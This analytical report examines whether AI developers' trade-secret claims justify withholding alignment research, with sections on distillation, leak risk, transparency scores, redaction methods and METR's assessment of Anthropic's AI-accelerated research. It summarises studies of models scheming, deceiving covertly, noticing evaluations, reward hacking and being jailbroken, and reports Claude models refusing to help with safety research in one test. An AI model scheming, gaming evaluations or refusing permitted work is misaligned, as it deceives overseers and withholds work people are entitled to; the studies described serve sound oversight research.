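The $500 million in the invented cases is not absurd. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reported that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's annual recurring revenue of more than $65 billion. That revenue is about $5.4 billion a month, so $500 million would mean that an extra month's lead protects a little under a tenth of a month's revenue. The true amount could be lower if customers rarely switch.

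A rival's gain could also be far higher. According to Mowshowitz's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. If each improvement speeds up the next, a month that a rival gains from a leak could grow into several months. A developer that believes this has good reason to guard its recipes closely, especially the ones its AI researchers use.

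### Distillation by Chinese developers

A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Toner told the senators there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were doing this to American models. Anthropic had given the most detailed account, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

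But she called distillation "far from the only factor" in how closely Chinese companies follow American ones, and thought several others were at least as important. Chinese researchers make real advances themselves, and American companies are vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Distillation cannot copy a whole model. It mainly supplies training data, which lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of development. Public evidence does not show how much it has helped.

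Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The follower would still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Data is not much of an obstacle. DeepSeek used around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to pass on some of its R1 model's abilities to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

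A company that can gather that much from a product would gain very little from a few hundred ordinary transcripts in an alignment study, though it would gain more from raw chains of thought.

Toner also listed what governments and the public most need to know about frontier AI. Her list included the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the goals companies train their models to pursue, the companies' reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, and how far AI has automated their research. She saw little overlap between these and the companies' trade secrets, such as architectures, training recipes and full datasets.

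Information about automated research, the subject of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, is the hardest to classify as safe or unsafe to publish. A figure for how much AI has sped up research seems fairly safe, but an explanation of which methods produced the speed-up may not be.

### What a foreign state could gain

The value of a month's lead to a hostile state can't sensibly be measured in dollars. The state might use a better model for espionage or cyberattacks, so a small chance of a leak could be worth taking very seriously even if the company's own expected loss were modest.

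A foreign state would probably want the model's weights most. Toner explained that a thief who obtains them gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the cost of training, and can modify the model freely. A shared checkpoint would offer the same advantages because it contains the weights, while an alignment finding offers nothing comparable.

Sharing a secret more widely gives a foreign intelligence service more people to bribe, threaten or deceive, and more computers to break into. If each additional reader brought an independent 1% chance of a leak over a year (again an invented figure), three readers would bring a chance of about 3%, and twenty about 18%. The actual risk may differ between readers, because a capable attacker will look for the one with the worst security. Material given to a government could also be stolen. Suspected Chinese hackers have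 penetrated American intelligence networks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

AI companies take the threat of espionage seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

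### Secrets that leak anyway

The usual reply is that these secrets already leak. Companies compete for the same few researchers, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers constantly moving between companies. A researcher who changes jobs can return every document and still remember which experiments failed. Buck and Anders report that company researchers sometimes volunteer what seems to be important proprietary information in conversation.

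Thieves have also taken information from AI companies. Toner cited an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

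In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could yet protect its most advanced models from sophisticated state-backed hackers, according to Mehta's summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Anthropic had acknowledged this weakness in its August risk report. Less powerful attackers can also succeed. Researchers from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

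These leaks reduce the harm an additional reader can do, because a rival gains little from learning the same thing twice. If a recipe already has a 40% chance of reaching a rival within a year, three more readers who each have a 1% chance of leaking it raise the total to just under 42%. Toner similarly urges policymakers to compare the risk of disclosure with the existing risk of a leak from inside the company.

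Publishing a trade secret can do harm even if companies already leak secrets. A departing employee may take a few good ideas to one competitor, but a published recipe reaches every competitor at once, including details that nobody could memorize. Existing leaks are a much better argument for showing a secret to a few careful reviewers than for publishing it. If a company's systems are already exposed to foreign intelligence services, improving its security would probably protect the public more than turning those reviewers away.

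### Whether secrecy buys time for safety

Some people who care little about a company's profits still want it to keep secrets. A developer with a four-month lead can spend two months testing a model before release and still be ahead. If a leaked recipe cuts its lead to one month, the same delay would put it behind, and its investors would press it to hurry. Other developers would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving everyone less time to learn how to control them. Anthropic cited this kind of acceleration when it defended its redactions to the British committee.

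This is a good argument for protecting capability know-how, but it depends on the leader using its lead for safety. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does. A company with that policy might use a longer lead to build a more capable model.

Secrecy could speed up the race by making research more profitable. Epoch AI mentions the economist Kenneth Arrow's old point that companies have less reason to pay for research when others can easily copy the results. If developers had to share their methods, some might invest less in finding new ones. It is hard to say whether this would outweigh the help that sharing gave their rivals.

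Secrecy about safety methods can also do direct harm, because a rival that lacks them may release a less safe model. Buck and Anders estimate that all of a company's private information would give them about two and a half months of foresight. They think the most important part concerns alignment training and how companies deal with the problems that arise. For example, little is publicly known about how leading companies train a model's character. They consider secrets about algorithms and architecture the least important for safety.

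The loss calculation can also be used to estimate the public benefit of sharing such a method. The public gains a safer model if a rival lacks the method and would use it, and gains nothing otherwise. Sharing methods that stop reward hacking is likely to bring this benefit, because capability teams want them too.

Sharing safeguards against misuse would achieve less with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. But few users would train a model to deceive them or fake its work, so a developer that learned how to prevent this behavior could protect most of the people who download its model. The best open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so withholding the method would do little to delay a capable model, and might mean that it is released with faults that another company already knows how to fix.

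## How often alignment findings depend on secret details

Nobody has published a count of the alignment research that AI companies withhold, so outsiders cannot say how often a finding depends on secret details. The partial evidence suggests that developers can usually state a finding without revealing such details, but that other people often cannot check or explain it without them.

The closest thing to a census, by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), covers only published work. They identified 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. To calculate how often trade secrets block publication, we would also need to know how many studies the companies finished and why the others never appeared. The same 80 papers could fit very different rates. Suppose the companies finished 200 studies (an invented number), leaving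 120 unpublished. If 90 of those were too minor to write up, 20 raised legal concerns and 10 would have revealed training methods, trade secrets blocked 5% of the research. If instead 10 were too minor, 20 raised legal concerns and 90 would have revealed training methods, trade secrets blocked 45%.

Published papers are also a skewed sample, because companies most readily publish research that reveals few secrets. Although these papers are good evidence that developers can share that kind of finding, they are a poor basis for conclusions about unpublished findings.

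### Findings that developers have published

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's researchers reached Claude through a public API that any programmer can pay to use. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

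Some of the tests measured scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing another aim. OpenAI had designed them with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one, an AI agent could get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and the researchers checked whether it kept the promise. They ran each of the 13 scenarios 100 times. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 schemed least, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

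In other tests, the Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

A customer choosing between the models could use these results, but a rival would learn almost nothing from them about how to train one. OpenAI published sample prompts and short extracts from the models' reasoning, but did not describe any model's training data, architecture or rewards. Those omissions matter mainly to someone who wants to know why the models behaved as they did. For instance, Opus 4 schemed more when it could reason before acting, but a reader could not work out why without knowing how Anthropic had trained it to reason.

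A month later, OpenAI announced a study that was more likely to expose secrets because it involved training. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo wrote a short set of rules against deception, then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read the rules and reason about them before acting. To see whether good behaviour carried over to unfamiliar situations, they used 26 tests that different researchers had built independently of the training tasks. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. In conversations resembling ordinary use of ChatGPT, deception fell by only about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

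The true improvement may be smaller, because the training also made the models more likely to notice when they were being tested. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, the models schemed more. Apollo could study this only because OpenAI let it read the raw chains of thought, which the company normally keeps internal. OpenAI granted access only for the length of the project and capped how quickly Apollo could request the chains of thought, which makes it harder to collect enough reasoning for distillation. The two organisations shared the training and test data, and OpenAI did most of the training.

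The public got the results, sample transcripts and an abridged version of the rules, but the announcement left out the training settings, the compute used and the earlier training that had produced o3. Another developer could try the idea without those details but could not repeat the experiment on the same model. The researchers therefore needed secret material to do the study, but OpenAI could report the findings while revealing very little of it. The company renewed its partnership with Apollo, which it would have had little reason to do if it had lost anything valuable through the arrangement.

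Both projects suited the companies that agreed to them. Either company could have turned down a study that would expose more, and the public might never have heard of it.

### What developers decline to disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, although more than half of the questions were new. OpenAI and Anthropic did much better on some subjects than on others. The table compares them with IBM, which had the highest overall score.

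| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquires training data | 8% | 25% | 100% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture | 0% | 25% | 100% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 37% |

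Both companies disclosed most about risks and safeguards, and least about data, computing power and design, which is roughly what one would expect from companies protecting trade secrets. A developer can therefore tell the public a fair amount about safety while keeping secret how it builds its models.

However, a company can score well on safety without letting anyone check its work. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce its tests of risks, and no developer released them for its tests of whether safeguards work. Trade secrets are a weak explanation, since a test of a finished model reveals little about how it was trained. Developers may have a better reason to withhold the prompts, since published prompts could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

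The zeros may also have legal explanations. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that reporting their models' risks could invite lawsuits from people the models harm. A company that leaves a question blank gets the same score whether it fears rivals or lawsuits, so we can't tell from the scores which motive it had.

IBM's near-perfect score proves that disclosure is possible, but not that every company could do it with little harm to its business. IBM even published that it spent about $10 million on one of its Granite models. But that model is small, and IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have more use than ordinary consumers for information about how a model was made. A company whose lead depends on an expensive training run could lose more by disclosing as much.

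OpenAI's individual answers are harder to defend than its scores. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which helps run the index, lists 29 questions about data and computing power. OpenAI's answer to 24 of them was "Not disclosed", with no reason given. Some of the 24, such as the size of the training data and the number of chips, are plausible trade secrets. Even the energy used could help a rival estimate the size of the training run. But knowing which countries OpenAI's data workers live in or what labour protections they have seems unlikely to help a competitor build a better model.

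Under the scoring rules, a developer could earn a point on payments for licensed data simply by stating that its contracts forbade disclosure. OpenAI left that answer blank as well. It had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in the previous edition, but declined to name one in 2025. The 2025 questions were about a newer model, so the answer may have changed, but OpenAI had evidently not considered this kind of information too sensitive to publish before.

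Some developers also withhold basic facts about their safety work. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and say how many people worked on them. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI declined to answer, calling the matter "company confidential". OpenAI mentioned multiple teams but gave no numbers. xAI reported three people on one team and one on another.

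A headcount would not help a rival train a model. The rival might learn something about a company's priorities, but the public would learn far more, as xAI's answer shows. Zhipu AI may have had an unstated reason, but disclosing such a figure can damage a company's reputation much more easily than its technical lead.

Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that it intended to share its model with independent evaluators but preferred not to identify them. OpenAI named its evaluators, which included Apollo, METR and the American and British government institutes, which suggests that not every developer needs to keep this information secret. However, OpenAI required its evaluators to get approval before publishing results from pre-release tests.

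### Why insiders say research goes unpublished

Commercial sensitivity is only one of several reasons that people who have worked at AI companies give for not publishing. Most of their accounts come from online discussions and informal conversations. These accounts don't show how common each reason is, because they come from a handful of people who chose to talk, some of them anonymously. Current employees may also want to defend their company, and former ones may have a grievance.

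OpenAI insiders disagree about how much the company withholds. A former employee wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and that the company should do more to release it. A current employee replied that most of the research relevant to human extinction was published, and that the unpublished work was usually about practical risks. Both may be right, because safety work at OpenAI includes preventing hate speech and self-harm, and much of that would not count as alignment research.

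The same employee thought that OpenAI rewarded people more for improving its products than for writing papers. The employee had never met resistance to publishing on extinction risks, but admitted to being unusually willing to ignore career incentives, and had heard from trusted colleagues about research that the company had blocked. Someone else with experience of OpenAI reported such resistance on a few projects. A former policy researcher there said that approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. That sounds more like an effort to protect the company's reputation than to keep its training methods secret.

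The effort needed to prepare results for publication is probably a common reason they go unpublished. A result good enough to guide a team's next decision may need weeks of further work before it is fit to publish. Two Anthropic researchers described a fairly permissive policy in which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the time it would take. One said the company published safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, but that some work stayed internal.

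Commercial sensitivity is still a real reason to withhold research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Those are different worries, and a single approval process can serve both. If six months is enough to protect most strategic research, the secrets in it do not last long, which fits the evidence that open models trail the leading ones by about four months.

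Companies can also make the problem worse through their choice of projects. According to the current OpenAI employee, the company encourages safety work that is also useful for capabilities. This is an understandable way to get safety methods into products, but it means that more of the research will contain something a rival would want. A company that did this could truthfully say that much of its safety research was commercially sensitive, but this would be partly because of the projects it chose.

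This testimony suggests that a company has several reasons to leave a study unpublished, and that commercial sensitivity is a more comfortable reason to give in public than embarrassment or lack of time. None of it shows that developers make up trade secrets.

### Information that developers chose to release

Sometimes information stays private only because nobody has asked for it. In 2024, when the Transparency Index first required developers to prepare their own reports, developers released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Much of that could not have been very sensitive, or the companies would have withheld it.

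In 2025, only 30% of the companies that the researchers approached agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues recorded three of the excuses, none of which was a claim about trade secrets. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this sort of transparency was unsuitable for a business selling to other businesses, and the third said its team was too busy.

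Even so, eight of the 13 developers scored in 2025 described how they protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. A company can evidently describe its precautions in general terms without making its weights much easier to steal.

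### Which kinds of study the objection fits

The trade-secret objection is weakest for behavioural tests, in which researchers give a model tasks and record what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with the research. The British government's AI Security Institute published this finding even though one of those two models was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

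Developers can often share the tests as well as the results. Anthropic looks for harmful behaviour with Petri, a tool that places a model in simulated working situations, and has released it for anyone to use.

Interpretability researchers study what a model's internal numbers represent. They might find a pattern of activity that appears when a model is about to lie, and they could describe it without revealing how the company trained the model. But to check the claim, a reviewer would need to run the model and examine its internals, which could expose its architecture and, without careful security, its weights. The trade-secret objection is therefore fairly weak against publishing an interpretability finding, but much stronger against handing over the model.

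Researchers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by making a model specially for the study. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then gave the model and a representative sample of its training data to other teams, which had to discover the objective. Because the researchers had created the flaw, they could explain where it came from without fully describing how a commercial model was trained. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

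Training interventions vary the most in how much they depend on secret details. Some can be described in a sentence. For example, Anthropic reported that a model trained on examples of cheating did not learn to cheat if the prompts in those examples had asked for it. Any competitor can try this, but Anthropic published it anyway. The company has also published research on making models safer by filtering their pretraining data, even though data is one of the subjects developers disclose least about.

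The trade-secret objection is stronger when a study measures how well an intervention works on a company's best model, because the result may depend on the rest of the model's training. In its study of beneficial traits, for example, OpenAI left 95% of the reinforcement-learning data undescribed. A developer in this position can nearly always publish the method and the size of the effect, but it has a much better case for keeping the other training details out of a public paper.

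Developers have their strongest case for secrecy when a study of AI-driven research examines a company's own systems, as METR did in its redacted assessment of Anthropic. The working methods in such a study would be as useful for capability research as for alignment. The case is much weaker when the study's agents experiment on small public models.

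## Publishing with redactions

When the evidence for a finding includes secret material, companies usually compromise by publishing an edited version. They can edit a document in several ways, some of which leave readers with much more information than others.

### From deletion to ranges

The crudest method is to delete a passage. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its copy included five text passages that were not public. If a company doesn't mark where it deleted a passage, readers may not notice the gap, or may mistake an incomplete argument for a weak one.

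Telling readers that a document omits something important reveals almost none of the omitted content, but it changes how far they should trust the rest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opened with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. Anyone who trusts METR can therefore judge the argument on the printed evidence. Readers have little reason to rely on such a notice unless its author has seen the missing text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts so the reviewers could compare them.

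With attestation, the developer formally states a fact that readers cannot check. In the invented study of reward hacking, the company might attest that it tried only four fixes, including the one it reported. This would address the worry that the team had tried thirty and reported one that worked by chance, without revealing the other three. But readers would have to trust the company's record-keeping as well as its honesty, since a manager could sincerely sign the statement without knowing about a colleague's unrecorded runs.

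A summary in words tells readers roughly what the evidence shows, but its writer can make mistakes. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) found that the summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Readers with only the summary could hardly have caught this. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed had it relied on the report alone.

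That report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But the report relied heavily on private evidence that it only summarised, including the survey and internal tests of research ability. The number of redactions in a document is therefore a poor measure of how much its author has withheld.

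A ratio shows how two quantities compare without revealing either. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The ratio does not show how much code the company has or what the code does, but outsiders could still use it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put it into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues rejected his conclusion, and settling the disagreement would require looking at the code.

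A range gives readers an approximate value. The company chooses how wide to make the range, so readers may learn almost as much as they would from the exact figure, or almost nothing.

### Ratios and ranges in the reward-hacking study

If the company in the invented study wants to keep secret how much compute it used, it can still show that the comparison was fair by publishing a ratio. For example, it could report that the changed copies used 1.08 times as much compute as the unchanged ones, and that the extra 8% went on running the grader. Readers could then tell that the changed copies had no more training than the others, while a rival would learn almost nothing about what the run cost.

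A range is more suitable for the number of training tasks. Suppose a reviewer checks 400 of the 40,000 cleaned tasks by hand and finds leaked answers in two, or 0.5%. That suggests about 200 leaks in the whole set, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to about 720. If the company disclosed only that it had between 30,000 and 50,000 tasks, the reviewer's best estimate would become 150 to 250 leaks. The range does little harm here because the small sample already causes much more uncertainty.

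Ratios are not enough when a result depends on the absolute size of the run. Suppose the model stumbles on a trick that fools the grader about once in ten million attempts. Once the model finds the trick, the reward makes it more common, and cheating returns. If each copy in the experiment makes 500,000 attempts, it has about a 5% chance of finding the trick, so the researchers will probably never see it. If the company then applies the same method to its commercial model, which makes twenty times as many attempts, that model is more likely than not to find the trick.

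If each copy had made only 5,000 attempts, the company could publish the same ratios, but the commercial model would have only about a 1% chance of finding the trick.

| | 500,000 attempts per copy | 5,000 attempts per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for changed copies, relative to unchanged copies | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Attempts in the commercial run, relative to one copy | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that one copy finds the trick | 5% | 0.05% |
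| Chance that the commercial model finds it | 63% | 1% |

Readers who had only the first two rows could not tell a serious danger from a negligible one. Giving a range would solve this. If the company said that each copy made between 300,000 and 700,000 attempts, a reader who suspected such a trick could put the commercial model's chance of finding it at between 45% and 75%, which is high enough to justify a longer experiment. But a rival would also learn roughly how large the company's reinforcement-learning runs are. Whoever makes the redactions has to understand what the finding depends on, or they may hide the number readers need to judge the danger.

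### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

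*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented". The access covered measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

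METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding without this uncertainty, as development "around twice as quickly" as a year before.

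The public part of the argument relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

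The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The ratio also depends on its starting point, so a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have made the later progress look faster than it was.

Readers would have had even less evidence if Anthropic had withheld the scores of its unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The internal scores make that explanation much harder to defend. A rival can learn from them how good Anthropic's unreleased models are, which has some commercial value, but not how to build one.

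*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

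Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, identifies two of the largest gaps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Mowshowitz identifies a third. The evidence divides roughly as follows.

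| Question | What METR could discuss | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | The trend in AECI, its interval and the alternative analyses | A wide range of other evidence of acceleration |
| How much of this is due to AI? | The estimate of about 80%, and the finding that compute growth is not the explanation | METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of it |
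| Will anything slow it down soon? | The conclusion that METR saw no clear bottleneck | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The Commons committee requested the full text a few weeks later.

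Anthropic's reason is plausible for the analysis of bottlenecks. If the company had found, say, that its researchers were held up more often by waiting for experiments to run than by a lack of ideas, a competitor could change its spending accordingly. The evidence about AI's share may also help competitors, because it could show which tasks the company's agents do well. It is less obvious why Anthropic had to redact so much of the other evidence that progress had sped up. Anthropic let METR publish the trend in AECI as a ratio and might have been able to do the same with other measures, but outsiders cannot tell because they do not know what the measures were.

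Readers also can't tell how strong the redacted evidence is. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that this evidence makes a better case than the public evidence. He also says that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. But METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

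A reader might reasonably estimate an acceleration of between 1.4 and 1.9 from the public evidence alone. The reader doesn't need much trust in METR to accept a figure of about two, but needs far more to accept that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because so little of the evidence for that claim is public.

Even so, readers can draw conclusions from the published figures, as Cotra did when she estimated how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently its training methods use that power. If the pace of overall progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before, and she uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights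 the two equally, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates about ten times.

That figure is close to the twelve that staff reported, though the polls are weak evidence for it. Anyone can criticise the calculation, and it reveals nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. But a reader who doubts that labour and experiments matter equally at Anthropic would need the company's internal data to check.

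### Two versions of the August Risk Report

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's second Risk Report, after the public version had come out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) dates the report to 14 August and says it covered the period to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

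Anthropic was less sure in private. According to Brinsa, in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra explains that under the July 2026 version, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause. By early November, the company was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

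In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

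A reader who had only the public text in August would have learned that the factor was below two, but not whether it was closer to 1.3 or 1.97. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast. In late September, Anthropic's published account of Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. If the August text and the September account measured the same thing, a reader could then have narrowed the factor to between 1.5 and 2, but would still not have known that Anthropic thought it might already be above two.

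The public version did include some of the company's doubts. A blog post called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reported that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, and that its best tests had become too easy for its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by how much bad news the company had volunteered, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", but he could not check that presumption against the private version.

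The public sentence was accurate as far as it went, since Anthropic's best guess was below two and it suspected that the true figure was lower still. But it is hard to see what trade secret the company protected by leaving out its doubt. Reading "plausibly above two" instead of "not yet two" would not teach a competitor any more about how to speed up research. The private wording is now public, although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. Perhaps the wording had become less sensitive by November, but more likely somebody shortened a careful estimate and left out the most important part, the uncertainty.

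### Reviewing a safety case from the public text

Reviewers can find serious problems even when they have only a published document. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on at least one of these.

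The reviewers used a public example to challenge the requirement for stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Nobody involved had to hide anything, so an AI system with similar access might do great damage without exceptional stealth. This is a substantial objection to the safety case, and the reviewers needed no confidential information to make it.

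The reviewers had more difficulty where DeepMind had left something out. The company had labelled its evidence for one premise "threat modelling and examples", but the paper contained no formal threat modelling. It also did not make clear whether the safety case covered the language model alone or included the tools and long-term memory attached to it. The reviewers could not find the hazard analyses that engineers normally prepare in other safety-critical industries. They did not know whether DeepMind had kept this work private or never done it, and those possibilities call for very different criticism.

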